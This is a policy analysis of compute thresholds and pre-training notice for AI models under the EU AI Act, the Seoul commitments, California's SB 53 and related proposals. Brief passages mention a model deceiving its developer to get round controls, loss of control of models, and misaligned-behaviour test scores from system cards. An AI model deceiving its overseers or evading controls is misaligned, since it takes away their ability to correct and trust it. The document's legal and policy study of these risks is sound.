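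The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before that point. The IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, concludes that such models are outside both the definition and the Act.

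Taken literally, this would defeat the purpose of advance notice, because an untrained model cannot be on the market. The Commission avoids the problem by looking at the developer's intention. If a developer was training or planning a systemic-risk model on 2 August 2025 "with a view to placing the model on the market", the Commission's guidelines expected it to notify within two weeks. The guidelines also treat a model's life as beginning with the large pretraining run. This reading is sensible, because without it half of Article 52's deadline would have no use. It does not settle what happens when a developer intends to keep a model for itself.

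Such models matter because companies often have their best systems internally before releasing them. Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. A developer could also use a model to help build its successor without ever releasing the original.

The case for excluding internal models rests on the wording of Article 2. The Act covers AI systems once a company puts them into service, even for its own use, but covers general-purpose models only once a company places them on the market. Pistillo replies that companies rarely use a model on its own. They connect it to software and tools, which makes it part of an AI system, and under Recital 97 a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The same recital exempts purely internal uses that are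 not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but under it models with systemic risk should always be subject to the Act's duties for such models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adopts this reading and denies the exemption to models with systemic risk.

Pistillo's argument is plausible, but it depends heavily on a recital. He rejects a broad exemption for research in another recital by citing rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that a recital cannot override an article. A developer could use the same rulings against him, and only the court can settle the point.

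Even if internal use is covered, Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo interprets the limits of that exemption using EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small, controlled laboratory work from work on products or production processes and treats only the former as scientific research. On this view, a model built to study deception under controlled conditions would be exempt, but one that improves the company's training methods would not. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because some pure science is done on an enormous scale, as at the particle physics laboratory CERN, and a discovery about how models learn may soon be used in a product.

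Putting a system into service for one's own use counts only if the use is in the Union. On Pistillo's reading, an American company that used a model in California would be covered if staff in Europe also used the model or its output.

The developer of an internal model below 10^25 FLOP is in an even stronger position, because the model is not in the systemic-risk class and so can qualify for the exemption for internal use. The Commission could remove the exemption by designating the model, but it can designate only general-purpose models, and a model that has never been on the market may not legally count as one. A company could train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, use it to speed up its own research and have a good argument that it has no obligations to the AI Office. The AI Office would learn of the model only if the company chose to mention it or an employee reported it.

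## The Seoul commitments and a proposed pre-training notice

On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises that the British and South Korean governments had sought. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the signatories, which include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

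The commitments have no compute threshold. They apply to "frontier AI", which *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, defines as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A signatory that expects to reach the frontier with 9 × 10^24 FLOP has therefore made the same promises about that run as about one ten times larger. The definition excludes specialised biological models, however dangerous, and general models slightly behind the best.

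### What the companies promised

Under Commitment I, the companies assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' lives, including "as appropriate, before and during training". Under Commitment VII, they publish how they are carrying out their other commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They "should still share" with trusted actors, including their home governments, the more detailed information that they cannot publish, "as appropriate".

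Together, these commitments come close to promising advance notice. A company that assesses a run before starting it would give its government whatever part of the assessment it could not publish. But Commitment VII has no deadline. A company could assess the risks in January, train the model until June, and send the government its assessment in July without breaking the commitment. It could also decide that an assessment before training was not appropriate for a run it considered routine.

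A company's home government is the government of the country where it is headquartered. For most of the leading signatories, that country is the United States. OpenAI, for example, could keep its promise without telling the British government or the European Commission anything, unless it also counted them as trusted actors.

The UK government had already described what a notice before training might contain. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), its guide for companies, suggested that they give authorities a description of the model and its data, the location and supplier of the computing power, and the maximum compute they planned to use. Asking for a maximum is sensible because it covers reinforcement learning that the developer might add later. The guide also suggested that companies explain why the run was safe enough to carry out and provide updates during training. All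 of these suggestions were optional.

### Belfield's list

In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Haydn Belfield (2025), a researcher at the University of Cambridge, tried to work out what the Seoul promises should mean in practice. He proposed eight kinds of information that a company could share before a frontier run. The paper appeared in January 2025, the same month President Trump revoked the American executive order, which Belfield still counted among the existing duties to share such information.

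| Information | What the recipient can do with it | Who should have it |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Reserve staff and computers for testing; guard against spying during the run | A government; the public if the benefit outweighs the help to competitors |
| Expected compute | See whether the run will cross a threshold; estimate capability and energy use | The same |
| Training data | Judge whether the model may acquire, for example, biological skills, and whether anyone could have tampered with the data | The same |
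| Expected capability and risk | Prepare defences and public services before release | The same |
| Plans for monitoring the run | Judge whether the company would notice an unexpected ability | The public, without details that would help an attacker |
| Cluster location, owner, power source and size | Rule out secret runs; identify who is responsible; assess threats to the site | The public, or only a government where publication would increase risk |
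| Security measures | Find weak points and offer help | A government; the public gets only an assurance that security is adequate |
| Evaluation teams, their resources and time | Plan the tests; later compare them with what the company promised | The public |

Belfield did not decide how much of the first four items companies should publish. He thought publication would have large benefits, because schools, universities and job centres could also prepare for a more capable model, but he accepted that competitors would learn about costs and release dates. A company could limit what competitors learn by giving its government exact figures and publishing rounded ones. Testers need to know the week training will end, but a school only needs to know that a much better model may appear in the autumn.

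The list includes far more than the compute estimate in a European notice, and most of the additional items help the recipient prepare. Before such arrangements existed, Belfield wrote, governments first heard of a powerful new model from the company's blog post. An institute that knows the end date and the planned tests can have staff ready on the day the model is finished. This preparation may be the main practical benefit of notice for a sub-threshold run.

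### Checking the figures against each other

Belfield also wanted recipients to compare the dates, compute, data and expected capability, because the four should be in proportion. For example, the run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips should take about three weeks at half the chips' rated speed. If the notice gave dates 60 days apart, the same chips could perform 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in that time at that speed, almost three times the declared amount and well above the EU's threshold. The recipient could then ask the company to explain the difference, which may be innocent. The chips may be reaching only 18 per cent of their rated speed, or the company may be using some of them for other work.

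The recipient can also use the amount of training data to check the company's forecast. If the company says it will train on 15 trillion tokens, the recipient can divide the compute by six times that number and get a model of 100 billion parameters, assuming a dense design. It can then compare the forecast with the performance of earlier models of that size trained on that much text. Belfield's list does not include the number of parameters. Adding it would make the comparison easier and extend it to designs for which the formula fails.

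Suppose the company forecasts that this model will match the best in the world with a tenth of the compute its rivals needed. The company may have been too optimistic, left out the compute it spent on synthetic data, or found a much better training method. The last possibility is the most important for a sub-threshold run, because a better method would produce the kind of model that a compute threshold misses.

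The check is also weakest here, because scaling laws describe how much a given method gains from more compute, and a company that has changed its method may be the only one that knows the new relationship. The British guide of 2023 included a partial remedy, which was to ask for evidence from small models. The company would train several small versions with the new method, measure them, and show that its forecast for the full run continued the trend. Some abilities would still surprise everyone, so Belfield also wanted to see the monitoring plans.

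Figures that agree with each other can still be false, since one company supplies all of them. A developer that wanted to report half its true compute could also halve the number of chips it reported. The dates are harder to falsify, because testers who expected a finished model in three weeks would notice if it arrived in two months. Belfield suggested checking after training, and again at release, whether the company had done what the notice said it would. This would catch some false notices, though only after the run.

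### Burden, leaks and secrets

In response to the complaint about paperwork, Belfield argued that companies already have the information. They know when, where and on what hardware a frontier run will take place before they start it, and the signatories had promised to assess the risks anyway. Writing this down would cost a tiny fraction of what the run costs. He is right about the largest runs, but a company may carry out dozens of smaller ones, and each notice would need its own review by lawyers and security staff. One notice covering everything planned for the next six months, as in the American draft rule, would remove most of that burden.

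To limit leaks, Belfield proposed that a company could tell the public that its security was good enough to meet its commitments, and tell only its government which of five security levels, defined by the research organisation RAND, it had reached. This keeps the details from the public but creates a second copy of them in a government office. Belfield said little about how the government should protect that copy, though such protection had been one of the American trade groups' main worries about the draft rule.

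He was less concerned about revealing the location of a cluster. He thought only a frontier training run would justify a site as large as one gigawatt, and satellite pictures can show such a site's gas turbines or its connection to a power station. This argument does not apply to small runs. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips uses around a hundredth as much electricity and could be one hall in an ordinary data centre, so an attacker could learn something new from a published address.

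Commercial secrecy is the hardest objection to answer. If a rival learned when a run would end, it could bring forward its own release. Companies also buy or build datasets without their competitors knowing. Belfield mentioned the allegation that some keep their data secret because a description could help copyright holders sue them. He replied that Commitment VII requires companies to weigh the harm to their business against the benefit to society, so commercial secrecy does not automatically justify withholding information. But the company does the weighing, and it bears all the commercial harm while receiving only a small part of the benefit.

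In December 2026 a British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full version of a report by METR on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic refused because the redacted passages, if made public, could help other developers move faster. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that this was a reason not to publish the passages, but not to keep them from the committee, and asked to see them in confidence by 11 December. He was in effect asking for the arrangement in Commitment VII, with a public version and a full one for trusted actors. Anthropic has not promised to treat a foreign parliament as a trusted actor, so the Seoul commitments do not settle the matter.

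Competition law is a smaller problem. Authorities worry that rivals who privately exchange sensitive plans can use them to avoid competing. Belfield argued that giving the same information to a government, or to everyone, should not raise that concern. He said companies that needed to share security details with each other could share only what was necessary, or go through a third party or a government. His argument is convincing for notices to a government but less certain for publication, since a public announcement can also show rivals what a company intends to do.

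A government that receives several notices must also be careful about what it passes on. The British guide suggested that a government could share commercially sensitive information with the industry in combined or anonymous form. But anonymity would offer little protection, because there are so few companies at the frontier that most of them could guess who was planning the year's largest run.

### Whether any signatory has given such a notice

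There is no public record of a signatory giving its home government a notice like the one Belfield described. Some may have disclosed planned runs in the Commerce Department's survey of January 2024, but the survey was compulsory. The nearest public example is a general announcement by Anthropic in late 2026 that it had moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report.

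The safety policies that companies published after Seoul mostly provide for contacting governments at a later stage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's policy, under which the company aims to inform authorities once a model has reached a "critical capability level" (an ability that could cause severe harm without safeguards) and poses a risk that the company has not dealt with. This notice would come when the model already exists. The study gave the policy half marks for sharing information because it was full of words like "may" and "aim to".

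Agreements with government testing institutes might have filled the gap, but the announcements of them mention "information-sharing" in general terms, not notice before training. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, from the institute's parent agency, NIST, describes access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said the agreements with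 Anthropic and OpenAI were still running in updated form.

The British agreements are similar. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), Google DeepMind gives the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) priority access to its frontier models and exchanges technical information with it, including signs that AI progress is accelerating. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* mentions a possible programme for sharing technical information. Both provisions are broad enough to cover plans for a training run, but neither document requires the company to share them, and neither is legally binding.

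Companies have nevertheless probably shared rough dates informally, because an institute that is going to test a model before release needs to know roughly when it will arrive. Outsiders might not hear about this. When a member of parliament asked which companies had given AISI early access to their latest models, the minister answered that the government does not give a "running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

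Even access to finished models has been unreliable. Four developers agreed in 2023 to let the British institute (AISI) test models before release, but by late April 2024 three had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that in September 2026 the Trump administration asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. AISI's director wrote in a letter that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but had received no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

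The following month a British minister said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express). The White House had meanwhile agreed its own voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with leading developers. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a step towards self-regulation. A company willing to give a foreign institute advance notice may therefore face objections from its own government.

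### Why the riskiest runs may go unreported

A simple example shows who is likely to volunteer. Suppose that giving notice costs a developer 1 unit, in staff time and the risk of leaks. Earlier testing by an institute is worth 3 units, because the developer can release the model sooner and with more confidence. But if scrutiny finds a fault, the developer loses 6 units through delay, redesign or stricter rules. If *p* is the chance that scrutiny will find a fault, the developer can expect to gain

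3 − 1 − 6*p* = 2 − 6*p*

from giving notice, and nothing from staying silent. Notice pays only if *p* is below one third. A developer that puts the chance at 10 per cent gains 1.4 units by giving notice, and one that puts it at 50 per cent loses 1 unit.

Suppose ten developers have chances of 5 per cent, 15 per cent, 25 per cent and so on up to 95 per cent that scrutiny would find a fault in their run. Only the first three give notice. Scrutiny of all ten runs would find five faults on average, but scrutiny of those three would find less than half a fault. The authority learns of 30 per cent of the runs and 9 per cent of the faults, and may think that sub-threshold runs are fairly safe.

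The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what could change a developer's decision. If giving notice were no burden, developers would volunteer as long as the chance of a fault being found was no more than one half. If the authority instead halved the burden of a found fault, for example by helping to fix the problem rather than imposing new duties, they would volunteer up to a chance of two thirds. An institute that is too busy to test small models cannot offer the 3 units of benefit, so no developer would give it notice. Developers below a threshold also have more to lose than those above it, because a fault might lead to designation.

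The example assumes that the developer loses nothing from a fault if the authority never hears of the run, but the fault may come to light after release. If the developer expects an even chance of this, with a loss of 8 units, its expected loss from staying silent is 4*p*. Giving notice is then the better choice for any *p* below 1, so all ten developers would volunteer. Strong liability rules could have this effect. Without them, much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people, and the developer would have less reason to take it into account.

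The developer must also estimate its own chance of a fault, and before training it can base that estimate only on its plans and its earlier models. This uncertainty is an advantage of asking for notice early. If all ten developers could only guess that their chance was about 20 per cent, all ten would volunteer notice, including those whose models later turned out badly. Once each had tested its own model, those with bad results would have a reason not to give notice.

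### What an authority can learn from silence

Economists who study disclosure answer this kind of pessimism by arguing that if good companies have a reason to reveal what they know, an authority can infer that a silent company probably has something to hide. In the example, the seven silent developers have an average chance of a fault of 65 per cent. Suppose the authority works this out and imposes precautions on all seven, so that each loses 6 × 0.65 = 3.9 units. The developer with a 35 per cent chance would lose 0.1 units by giving notice, so it comes forward. Even the developer with a 95 per cent chance would lose 3.7 units by giving notice, slightly less than the 3.9 it loses by staying silent.

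With a smaller benefit from early testing, the same thing would happen in steps. The safest of the silent developers would give notice to avoid being grouped with the others. Those still silent would then be less safe on average, which would give the next safest a reason to give notice, until only the least safe were left. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for AI training, a voluntary system could reveal nearly as much as a compulsory one.

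It fails if the authority does not know who is training. Suppose the seven silent developers are among 500 silent companies that could have rented 10,000 chips for three weeks, and the other 493 are not training anything. The average chance of a fault among the 500 is below 1 per cent. Precautions proportionate to that chance would cost each company about 0.05 units, so the developer with a 35 per cent chance of a fault and the six riskier ones do better by staying silent. The authority could impose the full precautions on all 500, but nearly all of the cost would fall on companies with nothing to report.

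The Seoul commitments reduce this difficulty a little, because they list companies that an authority can expect to hear from. A whole year of silence from OpenAI would justify some suspicion. But a large developer does many runs, and an authority that receives notice of three cannot tell whether there was a fourth. The phrase "as appropriate" and the exception for commercial secrets also give every signatory a respectable reason for saying nothing. An authority therefore has less reason to be suspicious of silence than in the economists' model, where honest companies have no reason to stay silent.

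Unravelling also requires an authority that can act on its suspicions, and AISI cannot. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Byrne chairs, points out in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to models. The committee lists weak controls on training among ten gaps in British law. It wants a separate regulator with the power to pause high-risk training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Such a regulator could make silence risky for a developer it already suspected, but it would first have to find out that the developer was training a model.

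## California's threshold and the Claude models trained below it

California has made some of the companies' Seoul promises mandatory. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Its threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in the law's first year took fewer operations to train, so SB 53's duties for individual models probably did not apply to them.

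### What counts towards 10^26

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model learns from broad data and can adapt to many tasks, so a specialised biological model falls outside the definition however much compute its training uses. The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

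Suppose a developer releases a model after 8 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and 1.5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, a total of 9.5 × 10^25. If an update took another 10^25 operations, the total would rise to 1.05 × 10^26, and the updated model would be a frontier model although the original was not.

SB 53 does not mention synthetic data, whereas the EU's guidelines count the compute used to generate it if the developer keeps the data private. If this developer had also used 10^25 operations to generate private training text, the first release's total would be 1.05 × 10^26 under the EU's method, but probably still 9.5 × 10^25 in California. SB 53 does not mention distillation either. The total for a fine-tuned copy of a large model includes all of the large model's compute, but the total for a new small model trained on the large model's answers appears to start from zero.

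The law also leaves a gap when one company builds on another's model. A company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model, but on this wording neither company becomes a frontier developer by making it. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. That threshold was 3 × 10^25 operations, according to a California Assembly analysis, and it applied only to companies that started from a model the bill already covered, so it would not have covered the second company either.

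### Duties of the company and duties for each model

A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins to train its first frontier model, and the law has no procedure for losing that status. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has more duties. But most of these duties apply only to its frontier models. The table shows the position of a large frontier developer that has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and three others with 7 × 10^25, 4 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^24.

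| Rule | The model above 10^26 | The three models below |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Applies | Does not apply |
| Publish a transparency report by the day of release | Applies | Does not apply |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Applies | Does not apply |
| Report critical safety incidents | Applies | Encouraged |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Applies | Does not apply |
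| Do not silence or punish safety staff who report a danger | Applies | Applies |

The framework explains how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as a model's intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers.

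The last row of the table differs from the others because the whistleblower section covers danger from any foundation model, not just frontier models. An employee whose job is to assess such dangers is therefore protected if they go to the Attorney General or a federal authority about the model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations. If the company had never started a run above 10^26, it would not be a frontier developer, and its staff would not have this protection.

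### What the state learns, and when

SB 53 does not require notice before training, even for the largest runs. Suppose a large developer starts a run of 2 × 10^26 operations in March, uses the model internally from July and releases it in October. It would become a frontier developer in March but would not have to tell anyone. Its first scheduled report would be a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks of internal use. Large frontier developers normally send these summaries every three months to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. The developer would publish its transparency report in October. A developer that told California about a planned run of 9 × 10^25 operations would be doing more than the law requires of any developer.

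A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts as an incident only if it kills or injures someone, and catastrophic harm counts only on the scale described above. A model deceiving its own developer to get round controls also counts, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably qualify only as this kind of deception, if at all.

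The channel for voluntary reports covers incidents, not plans. Frontier developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report critical safety incidents with models below the threshold. However, the law defines such incidents as involving frontier models, so read literally, it excludes incidents with smaller models. A court would probably reject that reading, since it would leave the encouragement with no effect. In early 2026, the office had not yet launched its official reporting system and was giving out contact details instead, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

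A developer that has never trained a frontier model can use the channel only as a member of the public. The office must review reports from frontier developers but need not review those from the public, so a start-up's warning about its unusually capable small model might go unread.

Incident reports, summaries on internal use and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public records law. A letter about a planned run is none of these, so the state might have to disclose it, and the developer would have to rely on more general protection for trade secrets. If the letter concerned only a model below the threshold, SB 53's ban on false statements would not apply to it.

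### New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Both SB 53 and New York's law, the RAISE Act, require developers to publish safety frameworks and report on their models and incidents. This approach relies on companies to assess their own risks and gives the state some means of checking.

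In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. The blogger thezvi described it in *AI #179 Part 2* as essentially a national version of the California and New York laws. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that it would add audits that depend on a company's revenue and resources. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

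According to thezvi, the bill's full licensing scheme would apply only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending. thezvi also objected that the bill would permanently override state laws and leave enforcement to one federal official. If that official did nothing, no state could step in. California would probably also lose the power to lower its own threshold.

### The Claude models below the threshold

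On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed that most of that year's Claude models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. He was arguing against a proposal to limit pretraining loss, not discussing SB 53. But his figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, as Anthropic's Sam McCandlish later confirmed, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. These are the main stages that SB 53 counts, so a total calculated under the law should be close to Kaplan's.

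Kaplan did not say which models were below the threshold. In the same LessWrong discussion, user Vladimir Nesov guessed that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, were above it, probably along with Opus 5.5, and that several earlier Opus models were below it. If he is right, Anthropic, like the company in the table, has full duties for a few models and almost none for the rest.

Anthropic also publishes safety information about its smaller models in system cards, the reports it issues with its models. According to results IT之家 quotes from recent system cards, the small model Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 on an automated test for misaligned behaviour and the much larger Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, where lower is better. Haiku may well fall below the 10^26 threshold, in which case SB 53 would not require a transparency report for it.

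Publishing a system card for a model does not show that Anthropic applies its SB 53 framework to that model, and it is not clear whether the company does. This matters because a large frontier developer can be penalized for failing to follow its own framework, but it can stop publishing voluntary system cards at any time. If a company extended its framework to smaller models, the Attorney General might try to enforce that part too. The company could reply that the law requires a framework only for frontier models, but a cautious lawyer would advise it to keep its voluntary practices in a separate document. System cards also give no advance notice of training, because they are published when the model is released.

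### Efficiency, counting and avoidance

A model can fall below a threshold because its developer has become more efficient, because of how someone counts its compute, or because the developer wanted to avoid the rules. The evidence for efficiency is strong, and includes Kaplan's disclosure and the sixfold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated. Nesov guessed that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that better pretraining methods found since then would cut this to a third. On those numbers, Anthropic could now build an equally capable model with 10^26 operations, and any further saving would take it below California's threshold. Developers also have a commercial reason to want smaller models, which cost less to run.

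There is also good evidence that the way operations are counted matters, though not that any developer has exploited it. The treatment of synthetic data can put a model above or below the threshold, as in the example above, and so can the number format. Modern chips perform more operations per second when they store each number in 8 bits instead of 16, and SB 53 counts each operation as one in either format. Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times faster in 8-bit, according to Nesov. Three weeks of training on the same chips could therefore produce 9 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit and almost 4 × 10^26 in 8-bit, without making the 8-bit model four times as capable.

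Outsiders cannot easily check such totals. Nesov, a careful observer, had estimated that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit format, three times the threshold. After Kaplan's disclosure, he concluded that Anthropic had probably used 16-bit numbers and about half as much hardware as he had thought. He now believes most of the models were below the threshold.

Threshold gaming, or deliberately staying below a threshold to avoid regulation, is a separate claim that the existence of efficient models does not support. Nothing in Kaplan's disclosure suggests that Anthropic held back training to escape SB 53, and several facts suggest it did not. A developer trying to avoid a threshold would normally use as much compute as it could without crossing it, but many Claude models were far below. If Anthropic has any model above the threshold, it must maintain a framework anyway,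 so keeping another model below saves it little more than a transparency report, which it largely writes already. Anthropic has also campaigned since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25, which would cover more of its models.

Other developers may have stronger reasons to stay below a threshold, and doing so can require only a small cut in compute. A developer that trimmed a run from 1.1 × 10^26 operations to 9.9 × 10^25 would give up a tenth of its compute. If methods improve sixfold a year, it would make up the loss in about three weeks. Cutting a run of 2 × 10^26 in half would set it back four or five months, which few leading developers would accept to avoid publishing a report. Developers are therefore most likely to game the threshold with models that would otherwise end up slightly above it. This should produce a cluster of models just below the threshold, as economists have found with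 mergers just below notification thresholds. Nobody can look for such a cluster among AI models while developers keep each model's compute total secret.

The incentive to stay below the threshold would also grow if more duties depended on it. At present, SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and report. In November 2026, Newsom released recommendations for much stricter rules, including compulsory independent testing and a state power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A developer might weaken a model to avoid a permanent outside inspector, even if it would not do so to avoid writing a report.

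### How a law can limit gaming

Cumulative counting is the simplest defence. If a law adds up the compute from every stage of training, a developer gains nothing by calling part of one run a separate project. SB 53 already does this for work by a single company. It also combines the revenue of affiliated companies in its test for a large developer, but it does not clearly combine their compute. A future amendment could do so. If a model is below the threshold because it is efficient, cumulative counting does not help, since there is no hidden compute to add.

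A capability test would cover such a model, but the developer could run it only after training. The test would also give developers a new boundary to target, especially if they choose the tests and decide how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities.

Company-level triggers apply rules based on the developer's size. Revenue and research spending appear in audited accounts, and a company knows them roughly before it trains a model. A company with $2 billion in revenue cannot avoid the rules by making its next model 10 per cent smaller. But these triggers miss small companies with dangerous models. In SB 53, the California Legislature noted that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

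SB 53 combines a company-level trigger with a compute threshold, but most of its duties apply only to models above that threshold. One way to cover smaller models would be to require a large frontier developer to report on all its training once it has a single frontier model. The November recommendations move in that direction. According to Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state's figures would then include a developer's smaller runs, at least as part of a total.

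Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk and supports the plan, warned that the law must define AI research in a way that stops companies from relabelling it. Otherwise, a company could report the same work as product development without changing its total compute. The plan would give independent evaluators access to staff and records, which they could use to check the labels. It is less clear which developers the plan would cover. The Governor of California describes standards for all AI companies, whereas Wiblin describes standards for every large frontier company, which would exclude most developers of small models.

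The recommendations would also count any loss of control as an incident that companies must report, whether or not anyone was hurt. Most reports would be due within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). From 7 December 2026, legislators can introduce bills to carry out the plan.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, which set the threshold. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition will apply to them, whether the definition is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Developers would find it hard to predict the results of capability tests before training, and outsiders find it hard to verify compute,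 so the criteria favour company-level triggers more than the present law does. The legislature would have to pass any changes.

### The dispute over 10^25

In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower American threshold that would cover Anthropic itself. It recommended that federal rules apply to developers of models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, if those developers also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to publish risk reports every six months, hire independent evaluators and protect their models from theft. The framework includes no provision for notice before training.

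Anthropic then turned these ideas into a draft bill, which became public in October. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* quotes a company statement saying that the bill represented the proposals in the framework. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the bill had gone to a small number of congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, a thezvi post that attacks the bill as too weak, quotes his remarks in full.

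David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked it as too broad. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported that in a post on 17 October he asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier and predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that on 30 November he said the threshold would impose costs on smaller firms and independent developers that richer companies could absorb more easily, and that it was about a hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27 FLOP.

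The June framework's second condition weakens his argument about small developers. A start-up that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, earned $80 million and spent $400 million on research would have no duties. The word "eventually" makes his case stronger, because the revenue threshold rises with inflation but not with the growth of the AI industry. More companies will exceed it each year unless the annual review that Anthropic also proposed raises it. The framework also does not explain whether a company that fine-tunes another company's large model counts as the model's developer. If it does, firms selling products built on modified open models could come under the rules once their revenue was high enough.

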